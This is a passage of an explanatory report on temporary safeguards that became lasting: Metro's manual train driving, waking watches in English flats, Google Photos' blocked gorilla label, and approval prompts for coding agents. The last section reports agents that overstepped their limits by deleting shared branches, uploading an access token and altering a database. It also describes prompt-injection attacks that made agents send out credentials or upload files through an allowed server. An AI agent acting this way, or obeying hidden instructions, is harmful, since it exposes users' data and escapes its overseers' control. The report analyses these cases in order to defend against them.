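Metro had already seen this type of failure. In 2005 a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains and caused two near-collisions. Metro then wrote a better test, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about it. The NTSB concluded that the test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten if crews had used it after their recent work there.

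### Whether driving by hand helped

The NTSB found that the Fort Totten circuit failed to detect trains "regardless of whether they were operating in manual or automatic mode". Hohmann (2009), a Washington Post reporter, wrote that manual driving was meant to make operators pay more attention and let them use their judgement if something went wrong. But train systems expert Piers Connor told him the design problem would still be there.

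If the operator of train 112 had been driving by hand, her console would still have shown 55 mph and she still couldn't have seen around the curve. If she had accelerated as quickly as the computer did, she would probably have crashed too. But at 25 mph she would have needed only about a fifth of the stopping distance required at 55 mph, and might have stopped in time. Manual driving could therefore help if operators stayed well below the limit.

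Train 214 stopped inside the faulty block because its operator was driving much more slowly than the system allowed. Driving every train by hand might have made an undetected train easier to avoid, but it might also have made trains more likely to stop where the system couldn't detect them. It's unclear which effect would have been larger.

Metro also addressed the fault more directly by inspecting all 3,000 track circuits and restricting speeds on the Red Line, where the crash happened, according to METRO Magazine. A lower speed limit protects a train whether it is driven by hand or automatically. Metro also moved its oldest and weakest cars to the middle of trains, although its chief vehicle engineer later testified that nobody had done an engineering analysis of whether this would help.

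Manual driving was a reasonable precaution in the first weeks, when nobody knew exactly what had failed. The argument for it became much weaker in July 2010, when the NTSB published its explanation of how the circuits had failed.

### Repeated attempts to return

The Associated Press (2009) reported that by 30 June 2009 crews had inspected 65% of the circuits without finding another with the same problem. In July the NTSB asked for a continuous backup that would warn staff when the system failed to detect a train. Metro replied that a supplier would have to build one from scratch. General manager John Catoe said in August that automatic driving wouldn't resume until Metro had corrected everything that had contributed to the crash.

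The NTSB wanted Metro to remove 1,482 circuits of the type that had failed. In June 2011 Metro still had to replace "well over half" of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro* (2011). Metro had built a tool that could find the fault, but deputy general manager Dave Kubicek didn't consider the tool finished and said automatic driving also depended on replacing the equipment.

METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014) reported that Metro planned to start by running about six Red Line trains a day under computer control, outside peak hours. On 13 April 2015 Metro expanded computer control to all eight-car trains on the line, but six-car trains still needed new software. Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015) reported that the other lines were still getting new circuits and would follow in late 2017.

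The partial return didn't last. According to a Washington Post story that the forum user davinp reposted, apparently from 2016 or later, Metro's heads of operations and safety weren't confident that the original software met current rules for protecting track workers. In late 2019, the local radio station WTOP (2019) reported that only a handful of passenger trains had run fully automatically over the previous decade, which is hard to reconcile with accounts of the 2015 launch.

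Metro announced another attempt in 2018. Fink (2018), in *Automatic Train Control Returning to D.C. Metro*, reported that Metro would limit automatic driving to rush hour and teach operators to use it. That attempt failed too. A later plan was to cover the Red Line and then the whole system during 2023, and *Trains* reported that officials hoped it would eliminate most station overruns and passed red signals. Metro brought automatic doors back to some Red Line trains in October 2023, according to press coverage collected in *ATO News Articles* from WMATA, the authority that runs Metro.

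The table compares the forecasts with the Red Line's lasting return on 15 December 2024.

| Forecast made | Expected return | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | "a month, a year or two years" (Associated Press) | 15 years 6 months |
| June 2011 | "several years" (Washington Examiner) | 13 years 6 months |
| September 2014 | All Red Line trains by March 2015 (METRO Magazine) | 10 years 3 months |
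| October 2018 | During 2019 (Fink) | 6 years 2 months |
| December 2019 | Five to seven years (WTOP) | 5 years |
| Winter 2022–23 | Spring 2023 (Trains) | About 2 years |
| September 2023 | During 2024 (WMATA) | 1 year 3 months |

The 2019 forecast was the most accurate of the long-range forecasts. It drew on a warning from an official at the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the independent agency that oversees Metro.

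### Why it took so long

Metro had recovered from a similar problem before. It ran trains by hand for 20 months, from March 1999 to November 2000, after relays along the track began to fail. It replaced thousands of them and then went back to automatic driving.

The original defect explains less than six years of manual driving on the Red Line after 2009. Greater Greater Washington, a local news site, reported in April 2015 that Metro had finished rebuilding the line's signals. By then the original reason for driving by hand there had largely gone, but manual driving continued for most of the next decade.

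Competing demands for time on the tracks slowed the replacement work. In 2011 Kubicek said the only way to speed it up was to give crews more access, which meant closing stations or running trains for fewer hours. Closing at midnight instead of 3 a.m. on Fridays and Saturdays would have given crews the equivalent of 40 to 45 extra days a year for repairs in general, but Metro's board declined to cut those hours.

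It's harder to tell how much of the delay was due to money. Hohmann reported that the fixes investigators wanted would cost hundreds of millions of dollars that Metro didn't have. But that cost included replacing the oldest cars, which wasn't necessary for automatic driving.

New obstacles appeared while the system was off, so even with sound circuits Metro could no longer simply switch it back on. After a 2021 safety audit, Greater Greater Washington reported that many operators experienced in automatic driving had left, the departments that maintained the signals were understaffed, and newer rules for protecting track workers conflicted with automatic operation. In 2018, the engineering firm Mott MacDonald had recommended new training, revised rules and equipment checks.

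Metro also had to prove the system was safe. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *WMSC Audit ATC 2021* (2021) found that Metro had been preparing to return to automatic driving without following its own safety certification procedures, and was missing required maintenance. The commission made 16 findings that Metro had to address. This lengthened the wait, but the commission was enforcing a process Metro should already have been following.

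Metro had similar trouble with its doors. Operators began opening them by hand in April 2008, after a suspected control system malfunction opened doors on the wrong side four times in 100 days. WTOP (2019) reported that Metro restored automatic opening in July 2019 but suspended it within days. Metro tried again in January 2021 and switched the system off later that year. Greater Greater Washington's *Metro takes one step back from automation (again)* reports that Metro told the commission it hadn't done a hazard analysis, and that the engineers responsible for the train control system hadn't been involved.

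### What manual driving cost

In 2009 Metro estimated that manual driving could add a couple of minutes to a trip from one end of a line to the other. When automatic driving returned, Red Line journeys became eight minutes shorter, and Metro expected to save one to three minutes on other lines, according to METRO Magazine. These savings overstate the time lost to manual driving, because Metro also raised top speeds on some sections from 55 mph to as much as 75 mph.

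Manual doors also make trips longer. WMATA's *Metro and Automatic Train Operation (ATO)* claims that automatic doors open 10 to 15 seconds faster. Over 26 stops on the Red Line, that would save between four and six and a half minutes. Metro also claims that automatic driving saves energy, but gives no figure.

Operators made mistakes that the automatic systems were supposed to prevent. They opened doors on the wrong side at least three times in the first eight months of 2009, and between March and May that year they opened doors at least 17 times on cars that weren't alongside the platform. Trains overran stations 144 times in 2023, according to The GW Hatchet (2025).

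At least one operator also broke the rule requiring manual driving. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation Violations Presented at October 22 2024* (2024) describes a Silver Line operator who switched to automatic mode in March 2023 and overran Innovation station by one and a half cars.

Some operators also passed red signals. In October 2023 one drove past a red signal at L'Enfant Plaza, towards a switch set for another route, while talking to a colleague on the platform. The train reached 13 mph before the automatic brakes stopped it, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overrun at LEnfant Plaza Station* (2024). Metro's claim that automation would prevent such errors was only partly true. The commission's *Red Signal Overruns presented at September 17 2024 Meeting* (2024) found that automatic driving wouldn't have changed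 the actions that led to the incidents it reviewed. Operators would still have to drive by hand in rail yards, around track workers and when trains in both directions shared one track.

### The return in 2024 and 2025

The commission approved automatic driving on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and Metro restarted it six days later. Trains overran stations from the first day. By late April 2025 they had done so 217 times, about 38% of them by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. That is roughly 50 a month on one line, compared with 12 a month across the whole system in 2023.

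At least some of these errors involved people rather than the computer. Operators sometimes pressed a button that cancelled the automatic stop, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025). The commission's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) records that Metro introduced countermeasures on 31 December and that an inspector visited a training class unannounced in February to check them. In April the commission refused to let Metro extend automatic driving to other lines.

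The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved automatic operation on the Yellow and Green lines on 20 May, and Metro started it there three days later. In the first ten days, those lines had 37% fewer overruns than the Red Line had recorded. By June automatic trains were running on every line, according to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reported Metro's statement that since December there had been "no safety issues" in automatic mode and no train had passed a red signal. The claim of no safety issues is true only if a train stopping three cars beyond the platform doesn't count as one.

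Manual driving is now a permanent procedure for certain conditions, including bad weather. Metro learned the danger of automatic driving in such weather in January 1996, when a train under automatic control slid on icy track at Shady Grove and hit a parked train, killing the moving train's operator. Metro's operations chief had told operators to drive by hand only in emergencies.

In April 2026 Metro's board backed a $913 million plan to modernise the Red Line, with platform doors and possibly no operators on board. A union spokesman called removing operators premature and said Metro should first deal with about $15 billion of repairs (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*). The commission said any further automation would need its own safety certification, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA budget plan that includes Red Line automation* (2026). Metro's chief executive,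 Randy Clarke, acknowledged that the 2009 crash had "paralyzed" plans for further automation for years (KSL, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). Trains could run without anyone in the cab as early as 2033, but the plan still needs funding.

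## Waking watches in English blocks of flats

In June 2017, fire spread through combustible cladding on the outside of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. By the end of 2019, officials had identified 428 high-rise buildings in England with similar cladding, according to *Building Safety Remediation* (MHCLG, 2026), the housing ministry's monthly data release. Owners of many such blocks hired people to patrol day and night, watching for fire and ready to wake the residents. These patrols, known as waking watches, resemble nuclear fire watches but must also evacuate a building full of sleeping people.

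### From staying put to evacuating everyone

English blocks of flats normally have a "stay put" strategy. Walls, floors and doors should contain a fire in the flat where it starts, so everyone else is safer indoors. The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) supports this strategy because it has worked for many years, but advises that it may no longer be appropriate if a building's outside walls can burn. Fire can climb such walls and enter other flats through their windows.

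The owner of such a building can switch to simultaneous evacuation, in which everybody leaves as soon as a fire starts anywhere in the block. Buildings designed for staying put often have no alarm that sounds in every flat, so a waking watch has to find the fire and alert people. NFCC's *Simultaneous Evacuation Guidance FAQs* says the watch should be able to alert all residents and start an evacuation within 10 to 15 minutes. This depends on the height of the building, the number of flats on each floor, how far staff must walk and what help residents need.

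In a block with 15 floors and six flats on each, one patroller spending 20 seconds at each door would take 30 minutes to alert all 90 flats. Three people could do it in ten minutes, but that leaves only five minutes to find the fire and climb the stairs. A common alarm, which links detectors to sounders throughout the building, would alert every flat almost at once.

Both methods fail if residents can't leave. When asked, the London Fire Brigade said it didn't record how many disabled people lived in medium-rise blocks with simultaneous evacuation.

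### The fire chiefs' guidance

NFCC issued its first waking watch guide on 2 October 2017 and replaced it seven months later with *Guidance to support a temporary change to a simultaneous evacuation strategy* (2018). The 2017 guide was meant to avoid moving people out of their homes, according to *Simultaneous Evacuation* by FIA, a fire industry trade association. Early NFCC guidance described the change to simultaneous evacuation as temporary, to last until the owner had fixed the failings.

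In the third edition of its evacuation guide, published in October 2020, the NFCC told owners to change the evacuation strategy only if other interim measures weren't enough. It also redefined "temporary" to mean non-permanent measures that protect residents during repairs, according to Fire Safety Matters' *NFCC issues revised building evacuation guide*. Because this definition sets no limit in days, a patrol can last as long as the repairs do without being overdue.

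The NFCC had become more critical of patrols by August 2022, when it published the fourth edition of its *Simultaneous Evacuation Guidance*. The guidance aims to "actively discourage the ongoing and prolonged use of a waking watch", and the NFCC wanted owners to install a common alarm as soon as possible instead.

A strict time limit would be harder to enforce here than in aviation. Ron Alalouff wrote on the trade site IFSEC Global that the fourth edition is mainly for buildings where residents would have to move out immediately if there were no short-term measures. An airline can ground an aircraft when a repair deadline passes, but closing a block of flats makes its residents homeless.

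In Parliament in June 2020, Sarah Jones, an opposition MP, proposed a clause under which ministers would specify when a building with fire safety failings must have a waking watch (TheyWorkForYou, *Waking watch*, 2020). The clause didn't cover how long a patrol could last. The minister, Kit Malthouse, acknowledged that some residents were struggling to pay for patrols but opposed the clause.

### How many buildings had a patrol

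London's figures are unusually good but easy to misread. In 2021 the city's fire commissioner, Andy Roe, told a London Assembly committee that 901 blocks were "on waking watch". A spokesperson later explained that this figure, which had tripled in a year, covered every building with an interim evacuation strategy, according to Inside Housing's *Number of London buildings with evacuation policy in place triples to 900*.

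The number of buildings had reached 1,006 by September 2021, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire commissioner calls for urgent action on unsafe buildings* (2021). Fire Safety Matters' *Urgent action needed on buildings in capital* (2021) reports that cladding was the reason in 718 of them. The others had different fire safety failings.

The London Fire Brigade later gave a breakdown, apparently from spring 2022, of 1,099 buildings. Automatic fire detection protected 993 of them and a waking watch protected 94. Another eight managed evacuation in some other way, and the brigade didn't know about the remaining four. About 9% therefore had a waking watch, so counting all 1,099 as waking watches would overstate the number nearly twelvefold.

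The number of buildings on the brigade's list rose 44% between September 2021 and June 2025, to 1,448, according to *The Hidden Risk Behind Evacuation Plans* (2025), a summary of the brigade's figures by the company Harris Associates. The Greater London Authority's *Simultaneous evacuation strategies* says the long-term increase came from finding more buildings with problems, and that the total can change daily as buildings join the list or leave it after repairs.

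A rising total doesn't show that individual buildings stay on the list for long. The increase of 442 could mean that 442 buildings joined and none left, or that 1,000 joined and 558 left. The totals also don't include start and end dates for individual patrols, and these can be missing from accounts of single cases too. In August 2023 Waltham Forest Council (2023), in north-east London, told residents that it had "temporarily changed" to simultaneous evacuation with a waking watch in its high-rise blocks. The page with this notice was due for its next review a year later, but it gave no start or end date for the patrols.

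### Fires in buildings with a patrol

There is little public evidence on how well waking watches perform. In response to an information request, the London Fire Brigade reported 34 fires since 2018 in buildings with a waking watch and simultaneous evacuation. In two of these fires, 23 people got out with the brigade's help, and in another nine, 461 people evacuated without it.

The second group averaged about 51 people per fire, which suggests that residents can leave a building in large numbers before firefighters have to get them out. But the brigade held no information on how often a patrol had played an active and effective part. Residents may have left because they smelled smoke, heard a smoke alarm or called each other.

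The figures also can't show whether a watch had eroded because a patroller was asleep, had left the building or was skipping floors.

### Who paid and who could order the repair

Most flat owners in England are leaseholders, who own a long lease on their flat while a freeholder owns the building. The freeholder is responsible for the building's safety but can normally pass the cost to leaseholders through the service charge, according to the UK government's notes to the Building Safety Act 2022. Leaseholders could therefore be paying for a patrol every month without having the power to order the repair that would end it.

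MHCLG collected the monthly costs below.

| Monthly cost of a waking watch | England | London | Rest of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median per building | £11,361 | £15,641 | £10,929 |
| Mean per building | £17,897 | £20,443 | £15,279 |
| Median per dwelling | £137 | £256 | £116 |
| Mean per dwelling | £331 | £499 | £179 |

Inside Housing's *Leaseholders paying more than £11,000 a month for waking watch* reports that the costs per building came from only 71 buildings and the costs per dwelling from only 65, with no information on their size or the number of staff. The median is a better guide to a typical bill, because a few large buildings can pull up the mean. IFSEC Global reports provisional figures from applicants for government funding, in which the mean outside London was £110 per dwelling, well below the £179 in the table.

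Most of the cost is probably wages. The median rate was £13.99 an hour per patroller, so keeping one person on duty around the clock costs about £10,200 a month. The median bill for a building would pay for little more than one person on duty at a time. Keeping three on duty in the hypothetical 90-flat block would cost about £30,700 a month, or £340 per flat. Inside Housing reported that some real blocks had spent up to £250,000 on patrols since Grenfell.

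Whoever was responsible for fire safety in a building, such as the owner or manager, decided whether to have a patrol, on the advice of a fire safety specialist. An owner who could pass on the whole bill had little financial reason to end the patrol quickly. The fire service generally didn't order patrols, and the London Fire Brigade said it had requested none in residential buildings between January 2019 and 23 May 2022.

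### Paying for alarms instead

In December 2020 the UK government announced a £30 million Waking Watch Relief Fund to install alarms and end what it called "the scandal of excessive waking watch costs" (UK government, 2020). Ministers expected the fund to cover 300 to 460 buildings, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament. That is about £65,000 to £100,000 per building, enough to pay for six to nine months of patrols at the median price.

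On those figures, many owners could have saved money within a year by installing an alarm without waiting for a grant, and some did install one. But the alarm required a large upfront payment, while the patrol was a monthly charge that someone other than the owner usually paid. This may explain why so many buildings still needed a grant.

The first fund covered only private buildings over 17.7 metres high that had unsafe cladding and where leaseholders were paying for a patrol. By the end of August 2021, owners had applied for funding for 384 buildings and the government had approved 264, according to the UK government's *Waking Watch Relief Fund Data as of 31 August 2021* (2021).

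The lawyer Sue Ryan writes in *Waking Watch Replacement Fund for 2023* that a second fund followed in January 2022 and a third, worth £18.6 million, in 2023. The third was open to any residential building in England with a working patrol, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Waking Watch Replacement Fund extended*. Inside Housing reported that the government approved about £71.7 million in total for alarms in 801 buildings and estimated that this saved leaseholders around £273 a month. The average grant was therefore about £89,500.

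An alarm is an improvement on a patrol because it moves detection from an administrative control to an engineering control in the hierarchy of controls. But it doesn't stop fire from spreading through the cladding. The UK government's *Waking Watch Replacement Fund 2023* calls it a "more sustainable interim fire safety system", to be used until the building is repaired. Replacing a patrol with an alarm therefore swaps one temporary safeguard for another, and the owner still has to make the permanent repair.

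Funding for these interim alarms has become long-term. The UK government's *Remediation Acceleration Plan update July 2025* (2025) promised a "long-term, sustainable approach" to replacing waking watches. Since 1 April 2026, owners have had to apply to a new fund, described in Homes England's *Interim Measures Alarm Fund (IMAF)* (2026). The fund also covers buildings that would otherwise need a patrol, so some blocks may install an alarm without first having a waking watch. According to Inside Housing, the fund is worth £62.7 million and will support residents while the government's repair schemes run, up to 2035 (18 years after the Grenfell fire).

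Replacing a patrol with an alarm could make a long wait for repairs easier to tolerate, because it removes most of a large monthly bill that leaseholders would otherwise complain about. But leaseholders couldn't order the repairs anyway, so the loss of pressure may be small. To test this, researchers would need to compare how soon similar buildings were repaired with an alarm and with a patrol.

### How far the repairs had got by 2026

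The UK government defines permanent remediation as the point at which a building needs no interim measures to protect life. At the end of July 2026, MHCLG was monitoring 4,697 buildings at least 11 metres high identified as having unsafe cladding. Remediation was complete on 1,833 (39%) and under way on 718 (15%), but had not begun on 2,146 (46%), which contained an estimated 104,000 homes.

The completed share is lower if the total includes buildings that MHCLG hasn't yet confirmed. It expects its programmes to cover between 5,800 and 7,300 buildings, and the 1,833 completed buildings would be 25% to 32% of that total.

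Progress varies greatly between programmes, largely because they started at different times. Owners had completed work on 478 of the 516 high-rise buildings (93%) with aluminium composite cladding of the type used at Grenfell. Work had yet to start on 14, two of them empty. But the Cladding Safety Scheme, which launched fully in July 2023 and also covers medium-rise blocks, had completed work on 127 of 1,438 eligible buildings (9%).

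The number of buildings with completed repairs rose by 152 in July 2026, but much of the increase came from adding 194 social housing buildings to the data, most of which had already been repaired. The overall figures since December 2025 are hard to compare with earlier ones because the ministry changed how it collects data.

These figures cover repairs, not patrols, so they can't be combined with London's counts to calculate a rate. The table shows the best available count for each outcome.

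| What happened to the patrol | Does the owner still owe a repair? | Best available count |
|---|---|---|
| An interim alarm took over | Yes | Funding approved for 801 buildings in England, though approval doesn't prove installation |
| Repairs made it unnecessary | No | Unknown: 1,833 buildings were complete by July 2026, but many may never have had a patrol |
| It was still running | Yes | 94 buildings in London, apparently in spring 2022 |

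London's 993 buildings with alarms don't belong in the first row, because some may have installed an alarm without ever having a patrol.

### A legal duty to finish the repair

Local authorities already had some power to force owners to act. By 24 July 2026 they had taken or were taking enforcement action against 921 buildings over 11 metres with suspected unsafe cladding.

On 14 October 2026 the government introduced the Building Safety (Remediation of Unsafe Cladding etc) Bill, which would create a direct duty to assess and repair dangerous external walls. Interim measures such as waking watches would not satisfy the duty on their own, according to Gowling WLG's *Remediation Bill* (2026). Fladgate's *The Cladding Bill* (2026) explains that a building would count as properly remediated only if the risk was permanently tolerable with all the flats occupied and no waking watch.

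Owners who failed to comply could face up to two years in prison or penalties of up to £500,000. If an owner still refused to act, a public body could apply to take over the repairs and recover the cost.

However, the Bill sets no fixed date for finishing repairs. Owners would have to act "as soon as reasonably practicable", which leaves room for argument about each delay, as does the NRC's requirement to correct defects "promptly". The government expects every building over 11 metres with unsafe cladding to be repaired or have a completion date by the end of 2029, according to a press release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). A block with repairs scheduled for 2033 would meet that expectation but could still need an interim alarm or a patrol for four more years.

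The new duty also excludes buildings that developers have agreed by contract to repair, because similar obligations already apply. In July 2026 that contract covered 2,621 buildings with life-critical fire safety defects. Work had not started and no plans were in place for 974 of them (37%).

By 26 November the Bill had passed its second reading in the House of Commons, and a committee was due to report on it by 8 December, according to BCLP's *Remediation Bill* (2026). The government's impact assessment indicates that the new enforcement powers will be available around mid-2027, ten years after the fire.

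## Two stopgaps in AI products: a blocked photo label and human approval of agents' actions

In June 2015 Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by removing the label. Eight years later the app still couldn't find a picture of a gorilla. Developers of coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and run commands, chose to have a person approve each risky step. This safeguard began to fail within weeks, and in August 2026 one major developer stopped using it as the default for many customers.

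### The missing gorilla label

In May 2015 Google released Photos, an app that sorted pictures by what its software recognised in them. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, saw that the app had correctly labelled his brother's graduation but had filed pictures of him and a friend at a concert under "gorilla", according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*. He complained on Twitter, and Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google removed the label and promised longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

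Software suppressed the word, so nobody had to patrol, drive or check anything. That made the block more like switching off one function while the rest of a system keeps running than like a temporary safeguard such as a fire watch. But it still stood in for a repair, which would have been software that could reliably tell people from apes.

In January 2018 the technology magazine WIRED tested the app on about 40,000 pictures, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites WIRED's report as evidence that Google had hidden the problem instead of solving it.

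The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023, with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas. It also missed baboons and orangutans, which WIRED had found five years earlier, so the gap had apparently grown. Apple's photo app had a similar gap. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling primates didn't outweigh the risk of harm. This amounts to adoption, because Google was now defending the block as a lasting choice, no longer as a stopgap until longer-term work was done.

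It is uncertain whether the block is still in place. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page about the app, states that the "temporary fix remains in place" nearly a decade later, but describes no test. Google has since rebuilt the app's search to handle everyday language and added a version that uses its Gemini AI models, so the 2023 result may not apply to the current product.

Keeping the block costs Google almost nothing, whereas a waking watch produces a monthly bill and manual driving made Metro's trains slower. The block only inconveniences users searching for their zoo pictures. Removing it could do Google much more harm. Nearly half a billion people search in Google Photos every month. If lifting the block caused one offensive label a month for every million of them (an invented rate), about 500 people would see one each month, and in 2015 a single complaint caused a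 scandal. Google's image tools also made further errors of this kind. In 2020, for example, AlgorithmWatch found that one of them had labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a gun.

The block also hides evidence that might justify removing it. Because the app never shows the label, users can't tell whether the underlying software still makes the mistake. Google could test this privately, but a manager who lifted the block would risk a lot of blame for little credit.

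### What an approval prompt does

Use of coding agents has grown quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most common coding agents. It runs on the developer's own machine, so a bad command can delete files or send out passwords.

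Suppose a developer tells the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. With approval prompts switched on, the steps are roughly these:

1. The agent lists the branches. It can read files and run a few harmless commands without permission.
2. It writes a command that deletes every branch matching a pattern. Because this would change something, the program pauses and displays the command.
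3. The developer approves it, refuses it, or approves it and tells the program not to ask again about similar commands.
4. If the developer approves, the command runs. If not, the agent has to find another way or wait for new instructions.

The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the command deletes the ones colleagues share. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from a log of internal incidents. The log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and one that tried to alter a live database.

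In those cases the agent did more than the user intended. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection). The fourth danger on Anthropic's list is an agent that pursues a goal of its own, though the company said it didn't currently see this in practice. An attentive person could stop all four when asked to approve the action.

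Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced Claude Code's approval prompts as temporary. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code launched with "the simplest possible defense", which let the agent read freely but required approval for changes, commands and network access. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers who could read the commands. *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls asking every time a "safe default". Neither description includes an end date or a fix that Anthropic still owed. The prompts therefore began as a permanent procedure, although technical protection could do part of their job.

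### How closely people look

Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. The company's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests, though users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

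Anthropic also tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore made testers less likely to refuse, but most missed the danger even early in a session. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to replace the prompts. Real developers might do better, but they would have to refuse several times as often for the prompts to be a reliable protection.

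Suppose an agent produces 200 approval prompts a day, one in 1,000 of them dangerous, and the reviewer approves 93% regardless of content. Over 100 days, the reviewer would see 20,000 prompts, 20 of them dangerous. On average, the reviewer would approve 18.6 of those 20 and refuse 1,400 prompts in total, only 1.4 of them dangerous. A careless approval also leaves the same record as a careful one, so the log would lack the kind of gap that a missed fire patrol can leave.

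Independent surveys also found a lot of inattention, though they rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, so their attention wasn't evenly spread, whereas in the calculation it is.

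Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than among the rest. Checking code may give developers a false sense of security, because a command that leaks a password needn't leave any trace in the code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may be more likely both to hear of problems and to stop reading prompts. The sample came from LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey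 platform, so it doesn't represent developers in general.

Uninformative prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py, for instance, looks routine even to a careful reader, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

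If fatigue were the whole explanation, people should do better with fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending email and spending money, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on an AI model to review them, and a third set rules in advance for whether to allow, ask about or forbid each of four kinds of action.

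The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that decided on each action individually, but it blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they then approved most of the agent's requests. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The difference is plausible because Yan's participants saw 18 everyday actions, more than a third of them out of bounds, while a developer may see one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones, all written in a technical language. Human approval can work reasonably well for a short list of understandable decisions.

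The timing of approval requests also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking for confirmation at chosen points during a task, instead of only at the end, shortened the task by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred this approach. Neither result shows that people caught more dangerous actions.

### Allow-lists and isolated environments

Users started removing prompts themselves. Commands on an allow-list run without approval, and users can add to the list by choosing not to see a prompt again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-list rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

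Some of this was a deliberate change in how people supervised the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. But Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They had stopped checking every step and were watching for signs that the work was going wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise a long task, but a single command can do damage before anyone interrupts it.

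In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out secret keys, and without the file limit it could change system files and escape the sandbox. Commands within these limits run without prompts, and the user is notified only when the agent tries to cross one.

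Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox in internal use, which would cut the 200 a day in the illustrative calculation to 32. The sandbox is an engineering control in the hierarchy of controls, and it works as well on the thousandth command as on the first. However, users had to switch it on, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that it protects them only if they configure it correctly.

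A test in February 2026 showed why such limits matter. An Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary instructions but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Blocking access to the credentials or to the outside address would have prevented this, but checking whether the agent was doing what its user had asked would not, because the user had unknowingly asked for it.

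Isolation can also fail. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran inside a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's servers. An outside party showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carried the user's own session credentials.

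### An automated reviewer

Anthropic's next step, auto mode, gives most of the approving to software. It handles each action in one of three ways:

- Reading and searching files can go ahead, as can anything covered by the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
- Changes to files inside the project go ahead too, because the developer can review them later.
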